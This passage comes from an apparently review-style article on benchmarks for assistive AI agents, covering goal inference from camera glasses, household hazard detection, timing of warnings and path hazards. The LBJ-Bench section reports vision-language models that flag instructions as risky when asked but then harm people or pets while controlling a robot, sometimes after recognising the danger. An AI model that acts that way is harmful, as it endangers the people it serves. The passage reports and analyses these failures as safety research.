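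### Inferring what the wearer of smart glasses wants

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested goal inference from video instead of written actions. They asked 363 people to act out short everyday scripts while wearing camera glasses, producing 3,482 recordings that total about 30 hours. Each script had a goal that a digital assistant could carry out. In one, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and then has a different kind of object in front of them. The goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled.

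The researchers wrote the scripts, so they knew the person's true goal in every recording. The models also received a transcript of the audio, invented phone data such as calendars and messages, and descriptions of the same person's earlier recordings.

In a four-option multiple-choice test where the wrong options resembled the right one, people chose the right goal 93% of the time and the best model about 84%. When the wrong options were clearly different, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. The comparison covered only recordings in which video and sound were enough to identify the goal.

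The models did much worse when they had to state the goal themselves. Another language model scored their answers, and in the preprint, Veerabadran and colleagues describe a scale of 1 point for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one. On that scale, the best model averaged about 57%, and the best of the smaller models, which would be easier to run on glasses, averaged about 49%. The share of fully relevant answers could be lower than these averages.

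Options help because a model can eliminate the implausible ones. In the preprint, the smallest Qwen model chose the right option 72% of the time but scored only 25% without options. A kitchen assistant could get some of the same benefit from a list of meals the household often cooks, though it would miss any meal not on the list.

People did not take the version without options, so the 57% cannot be compared with a human score. Several answers may also be reasonable. When two people compared the same pair of proposed goals, they agreed on which was more relevant, or that neither was, only 75% of the time.

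The strongest model in the preprint was GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date, so current models may score higher. A more lasting limitation is that the person in every recording wants help with something. A model that always offered help would therefore never be wrong to offer it, and the benchmark cannot test whether a model would stay silent when someone does not need help, such as while washing dishes.

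### Robots as the source of danger

Tests of household hazards often concern the robot's own actions. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. A model watches each video and has to raise the alarm, ideally between the moment the robot's movement first reveals the danger and 0.2 seconds before the outcome becomes unavoidable.

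| Model | Raised the alarm at some point | Too early | In the best period |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51% | 11% | 7% |

All percentages are shares of the 438 videos. Every video contains a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm immediately would have a perfect detection rate. The early alarms are the best clue to how these models would behave in a safe kitchen, and they suggest that the more sensitive models would interrupt constantly.

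### Recognising a danger without avoiding it

A model can also recognise a danger when asked about it and then cause the harm itself. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LBJ-Bench, which has 91 dangerous scenes and 12 safe ones in a simulated home. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door. The robot should refuse all the dangerous tasks because none of them can be done safely.

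Chang and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models in two ways. They showed each model a scene and asked whether carrying out a given instruction would be a safety risk. They also had each model control a robot arm to carry out the same instruction, without mentioning safety. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while controlling the robot | Caused harm |
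|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Ten of the twelve models labelled more than 87% of the dangerous instructions as risky, but only two refused more than 70% of the time when they controlled the robot. Qwen3-VL caused little harm because it failed at nearly all the tasks, including the dangerous ones.

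Part of the gap may come from the question itself, because asking about a safety risk directs attention to danger. Chang and colleagues also asked it only about dangerous instructions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Asking the same question about the safe scenes would show how much of the apparent recognition is a bias towards answering "yes".

The gap is still too large to dismiss, and the models' comments after acting suggest why. In 49% of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26%, it mentioned one or both but showed no sign of recognising the danger, for example when it used a baby as a landmark for placing an object. In 16%, it recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.2's failures were mostly of this last kind. It placed medicine next to a baby, taking care to avoid a collision but overlooking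 the risk of poisoning.

Harm was most common when only the image revealed the danger, occurring in 50% of episodes, compared with 25% when the wording of the original instruction made the danger obvious. Telling the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%. Asking them to write brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

A model observing a kitchen has the same problem as the model controlling the robot, because nobody asks it at each step whether something dangerous is about to happen. A designer could add that question as a separate check, which might get the model to report more of the hazards it can recognise. The check would need testing on ordinary cooking, where a model biased towards answering yes would give many false alarms.

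### Warning people before an accident

In *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared unprompted warnings with answers to a question. They played AI-generated clips of risky situations to five live services that process video and sound and can speak. In one clip, a child stands on a chair and climbs a shelf while a caregiver faces away, and the service should alert the caregiver. Each service received 100 clips of risky situations and 50 of ordinary scenes in which it should say nothing. In a second test, a voice asked at the end of each clip whether the service should step in.

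A language model scored the replies from 0 to 3. The last two columns count silence as 0.

| Service | Spoke in risky scenes | Spoke in ordinary scenes | Average score for risky scenes, unprompted | Average score for risky scenes, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 66% | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| MOSS | 20% | 42% | 0.31 | 0.98 |
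| Gemini Live | 17% | 24% | 0.26 | 0.70 |

Four of the five services spoke more often in ordinary scenes than in risky ones, so speaking was not a sign of danger. Four of the five did better when asked, which fits the gap that Chang and colleagues found. But even the best answers averaged only about half the available points, and they came after the scene had ended.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the timing of warnings. The benchmark has 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 safe ones, from driving, healthcare, industry and daily life. In one accident video, an infant starts to climb a crib rail and falls about eight seconds later. A warning is well timed if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident.

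Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the dangerous videos. Its first warning was well timed in 30.8% of them. It was both well timed and about the right danger in 20.0%, which none of the other twelve models exceeded. Models that gave more correct warnings also tended to give more false alarms.

The results were better for daily life than for driving. Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was well timed in 56% of the dangerous daily-life videos, and it gave a false alarm in 23% of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home, such as open flames, often look unusual, whereas normal traffic looks like the moments before a crash. But if 1% of episodes were dangerous, as in the earlier example, only about one in 40 episodes with a warning would involve a real danger that the model had warned of in time.

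Speed is another obstacle. Of the first warnings given after the first sign of danger but before the accident, half came 1.7 seconds or less before the accident. The test effectively paused the video while each model worked, and even the fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to process a few seconds of video. In a real home, that delay would make a warning with 1.7 seconds to spare arrive nearly two seconds after the accident.

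Speaking at the right moment is also difficult when the stakes are lower. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, included first-person videos of people packing, shopping or tidying a desk with deliberate mistakes for the assistant to correct. A response earns

$$s = c\,e^{-0.05\,|t-\tau|}$$

where $c$ is the quality of its content from 0 to 1, $t$ is when the assistant speaks, in seconds, and $\tau$ is when it should have spoken. If it responds several times to the same event, the best score is divided by the number of responses. Across these videos and the benchmark's other tasks, the best model scored 46.59 out of 100. General models spoke too often, while models built for live video missed events or responded late.

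This formula suits reminders about forgotten items better than warnings about hazards. A perfect correction that comes ten seconds late still earns 61% of the points, but a warning about an oily floor would be useless by then. The benchmark's risk warnings cover only traffic and crime.

### Hazards on the wearer's own path

In *EgoPass-Bench*, the closest test to a person walking towards an oil spill, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded walks with camera glasses and asked which objects might affect the wearer's path. An object counts if, within two seconds, it could cause a collision, block the way or require the wearer to start adjusting to avoid a later conflict. A parked car that narrows the pavement might count, but a cyclist on a separate path does not.

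GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, was much better at describing movement than at judging how it affected the wearer's path. In 394 comparisons involving the same objects, it correctly judged whether the object was moving in 91% of cases, but how the object's effect on the wearer's path had changed in only 67%. In 313 cases, it correctly identified both the wearer's movement and the object's, but it still misjudged the effect in 96 of them.

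It did worse still when it had to find the relevant objects itself, scoring 56% compared with an average of 79% for two people. Always answering that nothing was relevant would have scored 37%. The models often listed objects that posed no obstacle, and an assistant that did this would give needless warnings.

The walks took place outdoors, among pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, so the results may not carry over to a thin film of oil on a kitchen floor. The test also does not cover what the wearer has noticed or where they are going. The one-way door in Caglar and Sreedharan's kitchen would not count as relevant under the *EgoPass-Bench* definition, because it neither blocks the person's path nor threatens a collision, but walking through it is the mistake the agent has to prevent.
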